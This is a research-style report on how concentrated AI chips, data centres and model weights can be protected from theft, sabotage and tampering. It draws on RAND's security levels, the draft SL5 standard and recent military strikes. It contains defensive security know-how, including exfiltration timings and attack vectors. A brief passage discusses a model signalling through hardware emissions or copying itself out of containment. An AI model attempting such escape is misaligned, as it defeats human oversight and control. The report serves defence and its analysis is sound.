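# Protecting concentrated AI chips, data centres and model weights from targeted attack

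## What is concentrated and what attackers want from it

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips in very large data centres. The chips and the data centres that house and power them are together called compute. Each model also depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which the developers of the strongest models keep secret. A few companies design the chips, and a few own most of them. Concentration is the degree to which a few sites, firms or places hold most of the capacity or all copies of the weights. It matters because attackers choose targets where they can do the most damage or gain the most, whereas pump failures and lightning strikes hit sites more or less at random.

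Defenders can gather their most valuable assets into a few heavily guarded sites, or spread them over many sites and keep spares. Alternatively, governments can deliberately leave data centres open to attack, so that no state bids for dominance, knowing its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Choosing between these options requires some idea of what could be stolen or destroyed, how much of it is in one place, and who might attack it.

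### From the chip to the data centre

The chain starts with chip design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed the chips behind the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the computing power that the five shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at about 65.5%. Most of these companies own no chip factories and rely on contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing security rules by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that data centre operators have little leverage to demand more secure hardware because there are so few vendors.

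Ownership of the finished chips is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Both estimates are based on company accounts and analysts' reports.

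The companies that use AI chips often do not own them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The company with the most to lose if model weights are stolen therefore often does not control the data centre where the model runs.

Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.6 million. By Epoch AI's estimates, a good deal of the world's AI compute is outside these leading laboratories.

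In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 96 AI data centres it follows had a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment itself. It based the estimate on satellite images, building permits and company statements. The four largest data centres by IT power are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
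|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle ranks first by power and Colossus 2 by compute, because some chips do more computing per watt than others. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about one power estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so data centres close together in the ranking may be in the wrong order.

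The four sites together have a little under a quarter of the IT power at the 96 tracked sites. In September 2026, when the list had 86 entries, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the tracked share of global AI compute at 44%. Multiplying the two shares suggests that destroying all four sites would remove roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, and destroying the largest would remove around 3%, though power is only a rough stand-in for compute. On a world scale, the buildings are therefore much less concentrated than the companies that own the chips or design them.

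The loss could be far larger for a single developer. Epoch AI's site-by-site record lists Anthropic as the user of New Carlisle, which had about 470,000 H100 equivalents in late December 2025. That was roughly 40% of Anthropic's estimated total use that month, with a plausible range from a little over a quarter to a little over a half. SpaceXAI was even more exposed. Its two Colossus sites had about 280,000 each, together nine-tenths of its estimated total. Anthropic has since begun to use other owners' data centres, including both Colossus sites, so its dependence on New Carlisle has probably fallen.

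One site in these figures may also contain several targets. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. An explosion in one hall could leave the rest of the campus working, unless the halls share a power supply. Separate sites can also share a weakness. Texas has 14 of the 96 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Many newer sites are close to major power infrastructure and fibre networks, and some may depend on the same lines.

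The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the present record. The world's total stock of chips is also growing fast, so the largest site may not hold a growing share of it, but the value at a single site still rises. China has no known site or plans on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

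### The weights

Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are a very different kind of asset from the data centre that computes them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes them as combining everything expensive about a model: the compute, the training data and the improvements in method. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief who takes the finished file pays none of that. The thief still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but neither is much of an obstacle. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model in 2024 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know,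 and a thief might even be able to infer it from the weights.

According to RAND, the weights of frontier models in 2024 took up storage "reaching terabytes", with substantial growth to come. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. By contrast, a rival who wants another data centre like New Carlisle has to find the land, the power and several hundred thousand chips, and even the fastest builders take over a year.

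The size of model weights helps the defender, because large files take longer to steal. At one gigabit per second, an ordinary office connection speed, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy out. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, the same file takes about three months, and somebody may notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and little hindrance to legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and crippling.

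The number of places that hold a model's weights is harder to establish than the number of large data centres, because satellite images don't show copies of a file. A developer needs at least one working copy in each data centre from which it serves customers, and training adds more. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), reports that hardware in clusters of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly. One failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks, so engineers save the model's state at intervals in files called checkpoints and restart from the latest one. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

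### Theft, destruction and tampering

An attacker may want to steal an asset, disable it, or alter it. If model weights are stolen, the owner still has them and loses only exclusive access, but may not find out for years. After a strike or an outage, the owner knows at once and loses the use of the asset for hours or permanently. After tampering, the owner keeps using an asset that no longer behaves as it should. Guo and Tomlinson list threats of all three kinds, including model theft, poisoned training data, manipulated weights, and denial of service through the systems that supply power and cooling.

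A measure against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Encryption and an isolated network make weights hard to steal, but they don't help a data centre that has lost its electricity. A spare copy in another city lets the owner resume work after a fire or a missile strike, but it also gives a thief a second place to steal the weights from. RAND includes extra, less secure copies in its list of ways attackers could get in. An operator can detect tampering by comparing a stored file with a trusted fingerprint of the original, but this doesn't detect theft, because copying a file doesn't change it. Backups can also preserve tampering if they are made after the file was altered.

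The kind of concentration that matters also depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to destroy capacity cares about the share of it in one place, and the figures above give a fair idea of that. A thief gains nothing from a site's size and will look for the worst-guarded copy of the weights, even if the site is small. Tampering is most effective where many machines depend on one component. The Foundation for American Innovation singles out the management systems that control a cluster's hardware and firmware, from which a compromise can spread across the cluster. A flaw in the product of a chip vendor with two-thirds of the market could spread even further.

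The targets also differ in whether their owners can recover from an attack. An owner with money can rebuild a data centre, and one with a clean checkpoint can restart a training run, but nobody can recall model weights once strangers have them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### The attackers and RAND's five levels

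Criminals mostly want money, through ransom or resale. Insiders, meaning employees and others with legitimate access, may have a grievance or be paid by someone else, and they are already inside most of the defences. States want the technology or want to keep it from a rival, and they can spend years on one operation. Armed forces can destroy the building, as the 2026 strikes on data centres showed.

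To compare defences against such different opponents, RAND's report sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each named for the class of operation it should stop. Much of the later debate uses this scale. The last column below gives the number of independent layers of defence that RAND would require, so that the failure of one does not expose the weights.

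| Level | Whom the system should stop | Examples | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Individual hackers, capable groups with other priorities | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Two |
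| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, able to mount over 100 such operations a year | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations | Eight |

RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart the attackers in question, but it is more cautious about the top level, SL5, where an operator could only "plausibly" claim this. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for any company and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The scale doesn't account for insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

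The levels are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They include stolen passwords, software flaws, bribery, compromised suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Eight are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company that has prepared only for ordinary crime may not have considered them. Strong defences in one category do not make up for weak ones in another, since even perfect software would not prevent bribery.

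States also pay less per attack than defenders tend to assume. An intelligence service has already paid for its tools and people and can reuse them, so one more operation may cost a small fraction of the defender's estimate, which often assumes an attacker starting from nothing. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

RAND based the scale on expert judgement and did not test it by trying to break into real systems. Its researchers interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They asked how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company, and condensed the answers into scores from 1 to 5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others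 thought no system could seriously hinder a determined leading state. The lower levels are therefore a fairly solid guide to good practice. The upper two, which matter most for models that a state would go to great lengths to get, are better read as informed proposals.

The scale is also limited to protection against theft. RAND left destruction and tampering out of its scope, and the armed break-in on its list is an attempt to steal the weights. A data centre could meet every requirement of SL5, the top level, and still lose its power lines to a drone. After an attack on its equipment, an SL5 site might well stay offline longer than a less secure one, because RAND would have its operator put security well ahead of availability. Engineers would be forbidden to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault.

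## The case for a few heavily guarded sites

A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of a model's weights, so every extra copy increases the risk of theft. This is the main reason to keep the weights in very few places and spend heavily on hardening each site (making it difficult to breach).

### Fewer doors and fewer people

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaching any one site, and the sites fail independently. The chance that at least one of *n* sites leaks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 2% for a single site and about 18% for ten. The real difference is probably smaller, because sites that run the same software share its flaws, and an attacker who can breach one can often breach the others. A state that wants the weights would also put all its effort into a lone site, which would raise the 2%. On the other hand, the defender can put the money and staff meant for ten sites into one.

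When RAND (2024) announced its study of weight theft, it recommended first gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, and second letting fewer people use them. It thought companies could do both within a year, though few had. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops.

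Every site that holds weights needs trusted staff, and a foreign intelligence service could bribe or coerce any of them. The draft SL5 standard, the most detailed plan for such sites, calls for two vetted people to be present at all times in the secure areas. Keeping two people on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least nine people working 40 hours each. Ten sites would need about ninety people with the highest level of access, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

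Some other costs, such as the guard force, the vetting office and the design work, hardly depend on a site's size. If they came to $500 million per site (a figure chosen only for illustration), they would add about $600 per H100 equivalent at New Carlisle, the largest site by power, and $10,000 at a site with 50,000 H100 equivalents. The saving applies only to fixed costs. Shielded racks and tamper-resistant chips cost about as much per machine at a large site as at a small one.

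Governments may have their own reason to want few sites, because fewer sites would make it easier to monitor how a model is used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors have to see every running copy to do this. That is feasible if the weights never leave a few known data centres and the inspectors can check that insiders have not taken a copy out.

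### What ordinary standards leave out

A company that decides to concentrate its weights will find little official guidance on how to guard them. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, with the needs of a single-owner, single-tenant data centre that trains frontier models. It concluded that the standards were not written with AI training in mind, although much of what they recommend still applies.

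Ordinary security standards concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves the building, so operators put their firewalls and inspection at those entry and exit points. But in a training cluster, huge volumes of data move between chips inside the building, over networks that have no inspection points, and ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up. Isolating suspect machines after an alarm can also mean losing a lot of compute time. Except at classified sites, the standards rarely call for enough protection against signals that leak from equipment.

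Until someone writes a dedicated standard, the foundation recommends adapting existing ones. Operators should guard checkpoint storage as closely as their most privileged systems, isolate the network that manages the hardware, and plan how to respond to weight theft and sabotaged training runs.

Guo and Tomlinson also found no established standards or best practices specifically for AI data centre security in their July 2026 NIST draft. The draft is an early step towards developing them, but it covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate effort, and securing these is much of the work of guarding a site against a state.

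The draft points out that the parties involved in a rented data centre cannot simply trust one another. Customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from tenants. A dedicated site with a single owner and user largely avoids this problem, but leading developers rent much of their compute.

The NIST draft is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications ended up in federal procurement rules, so a final version could become binding on companies that sell to the government.

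### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for guarding model weights against a leading state. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. Contributors included OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

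The attacker considered here is a top-priority state operation, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of what is publicly known. It can also use access to networks and suppliers that the state has built up over decades. The budget is about five times the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra, so an attacker willing to spend that much would want more than to save the cost of training a similar model.

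Thiergart and colleagues expect the target to be a model that can do AI research by itself. Their main use case is a laboratory close to automating its research completely. They argue that a model at that stage would earn more by speeding up the laboratory's own work than by serving customers. The design depends on this assumption, because cutting a model off from the internet is tolerable for a company only if outsiders don't need to use it. A company that depends on selling access to its best model would find the standard much harder to accept.

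Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company can tighten its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly put up a shielded building or train a team of vetted custodians. Chips are the clearest case because designers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. A developer that asks for them later must wait for another generation of chips.

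The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. They can do that only if they have already done the slow work. By contrast, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders that a company could introduce within six to twelve months.

Preparing early means paying for buildings and chip features that may never be needed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme to develop the option, covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, and its priorities include public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Three of its authors work for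 Irregular, a security company that could gain from several of the recommendations, as the paper discloses.

### Weight enclaves and the bandwidth cap

The outer layer of the design is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several secure buildings, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Encrypted links join the buildings, and each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

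This network contains the weight enclaves, isolated zones that hold the weights and every system that works on them directly. Training and inference (running a trained model) both happen there. Each enclave has to be in a single facility. A developer can have several enclaves in different places, but no network may connect them directly. The standard therefore allows multiple sites but makes each additional one expensive.

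Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run inside an enclave, and nobody can write or try out code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs run outside the enclave, in confined parts of the wider network. Researchers in the city office can send the model questions and receive answers, but they cannot access the weights. This partly answers an objection that Thiergart herself raised in 2025, that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

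The last barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, which holds even if every software protection fails. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the limited capacity of a cable to a robot built too weak to hurt anyone.

The time needed to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at one megabit (a million bits) per second, copying it out takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table gives the time for other sizes and speeds.

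| Size of file | 1 megabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 9 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 93 days | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 5 terabytes | 463 days | 46 days | 11 hours |

These times apply only if the thief has the whole connection. If legitimate traffic takes up nine-tenths of it, the theft takes ten times as long. A delay of 93 days is useful if somebody notices the theft in that time or if the model is out of date by the end. To help detect theft, Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to track how much data leaves and check it for hidden content. They give no figure for the cap, which each developer would set according to the size of its model and the threat it expects.

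Shrinking the file reduces the protection in proportion, so a thief who needs only a tenth of the data takes nine days instead of 93. The standard assumes that the weights are far larger than anything that legitimately has to leave the enclave, and calls for other controls where they are not. A developer should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on its disks.

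The cap also slows legitimate work. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes per second, or roughly 31,000 tokens of English text at about four bytes each, which is enough for some 300 copies of a model writing 100 tokens a second. That is far too little for a public chatbot, and a laboratory running thousands of AI researchers would soon reach the limit too. The standard suggests sending out only final answers, without the model's reasoning, or only plans that weaker models outside the enclave can carry out. Systems that need a lot of data can move inside the enclave. A laboratory could also raise the cap, but raising it tenfold would let a thief copy the weights out in a tenth of the time.

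Limiting how fast data can leave does not protect short secrets. Thiergart points out that a valuable improvement in training methods may be only a few lines of code, and a kilobyte takes eight thousandths of a second to send at one megabit per second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, covers how to protect this kind of knowledge. Researchers also remember much of it, so a developer has to rely more on vetting its staff and limiting what each of them knows.

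An isolated laboratory still has to bring in data. Training data may contain material planted to corrupt the model, and code or documents may carry hidden instructions. Under the standard, everything from outside would stay in a separate area until automated checks cleared it, and people would review whatever the checks flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing detection method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The air gap and the cap therefore protect better against theft than against tampering.

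### Rooms, staff and chips

The secure areas follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Motion sensors cover the interior. Guards must respond to an alarm within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how the material is stored. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

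Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals from which a capable state can extract information. The standard therefore requires racks inside the enclaves to have shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold in power, over a wide range of frequencies. The shielding would also help if a model tried to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions, a possibility that Thiergart and colleagues take seriously. They have not settled whether operators need the full 100 decibels, which affects the budget because a large site has many racks.

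The same barriers could therefore hold back a model that tried to copy itself out. Thiergart does not think any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but expects strong containment to delay its escape.

The standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only those at the top level can enter a secure area without an escort, and even they have to be there in pairs. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights. Ideally the system splits the necessary cryptographic secret between them, so neither can act alone. An attacker then has to recruit two people, including a top-level custodian.

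This rule is especially important because private vetting is weak. A company can ask job candidates to fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, interview their references and repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. But it can use only information that private employers can lawfully obtain, and state privacy laws may restrict how closely it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such vetting may not be enough for SL5 and that companies may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

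Ordinary government clearances would create other difficulties. In 2025 Thiergart described them as too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign citizens in technical posts that it could not easily fill with Americans. Gekker and colleagues make vetting adapted to AI work one of their priorities. Vetting is probably the weakest layer of the design, but it also benefits most from having few sites, because a small group of custodians is easier to check and watch than a large one.

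The innermost layer is the chip. Software normally decrypts the weights before computing with them, so anyone who controls the server may be able to read them. Under the standard, the weights would reach the chip in encrypted form and become readable only inside it. The chip would block access to its memory, and the server could not override this. Data moving between chips would also be encrypted. Before receiving anything, a chip would have to prove its identity and show that it was running approved firmware.

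Parts of this already exist. Anthropic has worked with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, on a way to process encrypted data that only servers able to prove they are trustworthy can read. But according to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs are not built to resist physical attacks. Current products also don't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues of the most important areas of AI security, protecting weights while they are in use came fourth and a tamper-proof module for storing them came eighth.

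Even a perfect design would not protect a chip that an attacker had altered in the factory. The standard therefore tells developers to assess their suppliers continuously and test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

### The price in research speed

Every layer of security slows researchers, who can't try out code next to the weights or connect a new tool without approval. Thiergart warned that the extreme separation of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The standard is meant to limit the slowdown by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves and letting people and models experiment more freely outside. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the standard would slow a laboratory. A company that adopted the rules before its rivals did would also be at a disadvantage, so the task force concentrates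 on being ready to switch.

Training raises a more serious difficulty. Developers have begun to spread single training runs over several data centres because one site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together almost in real time. They warn that such links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker could intercept the traffic.

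Under the SL5 draft, enclaves at different sites could exchange large amounts of data only on encrypted drives that people carry between them. Delivering one terabyte a day this way averages about 93 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could synchronise once a day, but they acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule.

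They also haven't decided whether the rule is necessary, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. If the links can be made safe, developers could keep the other protections and still train across several sites. Otherwise, a developer at SL5 could only train models small enough for one facility to support. The biggest sites are growing quickly, so this limit may not matter for some time, but it would push developers towards even larger single sites.

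### RAND's design for inference only

Much of this difficulty disappears if a site only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that protect these models. Since these facilities do no training, they don't need the constantly changing software of a research laboratory.

The design divides the data centre into separate parts, so that a breach of one does not open the rest. Data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction, connect the parts. A diode that lets questions in can't carry weights out, whatever software an attacker has planted. But a useful model also has to send answers, so there must be a way out. That makes the protocols, the rules for exchanges between the parts, as important as the diodes. RAND wants engineers to verify the protocols formally, which means proving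 mathematically that they behave as specified in every case, whereas testing can cover only some cases. A proof won't catch mistakes in the specification, though, and it can't rule out a bribed technician or a faulty part.

Formal proofs are practical only for small and simple systems, so the designers leave out every feature the facility can do without. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a planning exercise that took a similar approach to defending an AI data centre against a state. They accepted a service that is intermittent and slow to respond, with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. They saw limited promise in the usual method of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

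RAND says operators could use proven technology to build its proposed facilities today. It acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim that the technology is ready still has to be tested on a complete facility. The design could protect the copy of a model that a government uses in a crisis, but not the copies that serve the public.

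### Protection against destruction

None of these layers would stop a missile. Thiergart and colleagues list availability among their goals, but their draft's rules for buildings cover intruders and leaking signals, not blast. The draft also leaves open how far secure areas should have separate power, cooling and fire suppression.

If everything is in one place, a single strike could destroy both the weights and the chips that run them. A developer could send a copy of the weights on an encrypted drive to a second enclave in another region. That enclave would need its own building and custodians, and it would preserve the model but not replace several hundred thousand destroyed chips.

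The delay caused by an attack could be as serious as the loss of equipment. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage will rise steeply once AI systems do most of the research that improves them. A developer forced to stop work at that point might never catch up with its rivals, and nobody knows whether that would take a delay of months, weeks or only days.

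## The case for spreading sites and keeping spares

A heavily guarded site can keep thieves out for years, but one missile could still destroy everything in it. Dispersal is meant to limit the damage from each successful attack, on the assumption that some will succeed.

### Smaller losses and cheaper spares

If a developer divides its chips equally among *n* sites, an attacker who destroys one site removes 1/*n* of the capacity. The developer also needs fewer spare chips as the number of sites grows. To keep full capacity after losing any one site, it has to build *n*/(*n* − 1) times the chips it needs, so that the remaining sites can carry the whole load. That is twice as many chips with two sites, 25% more with five and 11% more with ten. The spare chips can run low-priority experiments until an emergency.

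Spares also shorten outages. Moving work to machines that are already running may take minutes or hours, whereas a new data centre takes over a year to build.

Dispersal may also discourage attacks. An attack takes resources and risks retaliation, and a state that would accept that risk to halve a rival's capacity might not accept it to cut capacity by a tenth. The argument is weaker if drones are cheap or the attacker mainly wants to make a political point. In April 2026 Iran threatened Stargate UAE, an AI data centre in Abu Dhabi that had not yet opened, so reducing computing capacity is very unlikely to have been its only aim.

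### Regions and availability zones

Cloud companies have long spread out their data centres to limit the effect of accidents. They group the centres into regions and divide most regions into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones are far enough apart that a fire, flood or local power cut should affect only one, but close enough for customers to keep live copies of their data in two or three.

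The speed of light limits how far apart synchronised copies of data can practically be. A signal takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so a round trip takes half a millisecond between zones 50 kilometres apart and 20 milliseconds between regions 2,000 kilometres apart. A payment system that waits for a second copy to confirm every transaction works much better with the shorter delay. Customers therefore often copy data to other regions with a lag, and can lose the latest changes if they have to switch to one of those copies.

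The design works best when zones fail independently. If each of two zones has a 1% chance of an outage in any week, both should be out in only one week in 10,000. This calculation doesn't apply to an attack by an armed force, which can aim at several zones at once. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon said most customers resumed work in other regions. A customer worried about war therefore needs a copy in another region, preferably in another country.

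If the law requires a customer to keep its data in a country with only one cloud region, the customer can't fail over to another. Ukraine loosened its rules in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, so that state registers could move to foreign clouds, as Delo.ua's *Під землею, у хмарі та за кордоном* reports. But classified information still cannot leave the country, and a copy of state data must remain there, according to UA.News' *Ukraine plans to establish a data center abroad to protect government data*. The military is the biggest user of AI in Ukraine, and the head of the telecoms company Kyivstar says in Reuters' *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (2026) that military computing cannot run abroad. The most sensitive systems, which an enemy would most like to hit, are therefore the least free to move.

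Ukraine is also working on a data centre abroad with diplomatic status, like the one Estonia uses in Luxembourg. That status would give the equipment and its communication links extra legal protection. The government has not chosen a host country, and Ukrainian law would not automatically apply at the site.

### The UAE's 5-gigawatt campus

The clearest example of a government rethinking concentration is in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States. The plan was to put it all on one 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometre) site. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose American partners include OpenAI and Oracle.

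War broke out in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that on 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a video that used satellite imagery of the Stargate UAE campus. According to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the video threatened the campus with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out its threats to attack Iranian civilian infrastructure.

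Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published on 11 September, is the main account of what followed. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the video showed the right location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

Six anonymous people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, and four said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase is expected to go ahead at the original site with some added protection against air attack, while the rest moves elsewhere. Three said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, and another expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials were also considering building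 some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and timing. Asked about revisions, G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. An executive at a state AI company says in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that work on Stargate UAE never stopped and that its first 200 megawatts are nearly finished.

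G42's statement and the anonymous accounts are compatible, because most of the reported changes concern later phases. But if the first phase stays where it is, a fifth of the planned capacity will still be at one site, whose location Iran has already published. The UAE is small and close to Iran, so spreading the other four-fifths around the country would reduce the damage from each missile without putting any site out of range. Sites that serve foreign customers may also share the same undersea cables. In October Iran's security chief named data centres and cables as targets if fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

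### Building underground

A government that can't move its data centres out of range can try to bury them. The idea has spread beyond data centres in the UAE, where parts of Dubai's new airport may also go below ground (Warner, 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*).

Ukraine began planning for this after Russia stepped up attacks on Ukrainian data centres in autumn 2026. Delo.ua describes three options, which some facilities may combine: putting systems underground, moving them to the cloud, or moving them abroad. These are mostly still plans. Komersant's *Vodafone Will Build a Tier III Underground Data Center in Ukraine* describes an underground data centre, also still planned, that would keep critical data inside the country.

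Russia faces the same problem. In The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*, a former head of Yandex Ukraine estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones. In guidelines from October 2026, Russia's digital ministry sorts data centres into three tiers by how much harm an outage would do. The top tier covers sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. It recommends putting strategic sites underground and protecting existing ones with camouflage, stronger structures and drone defences.

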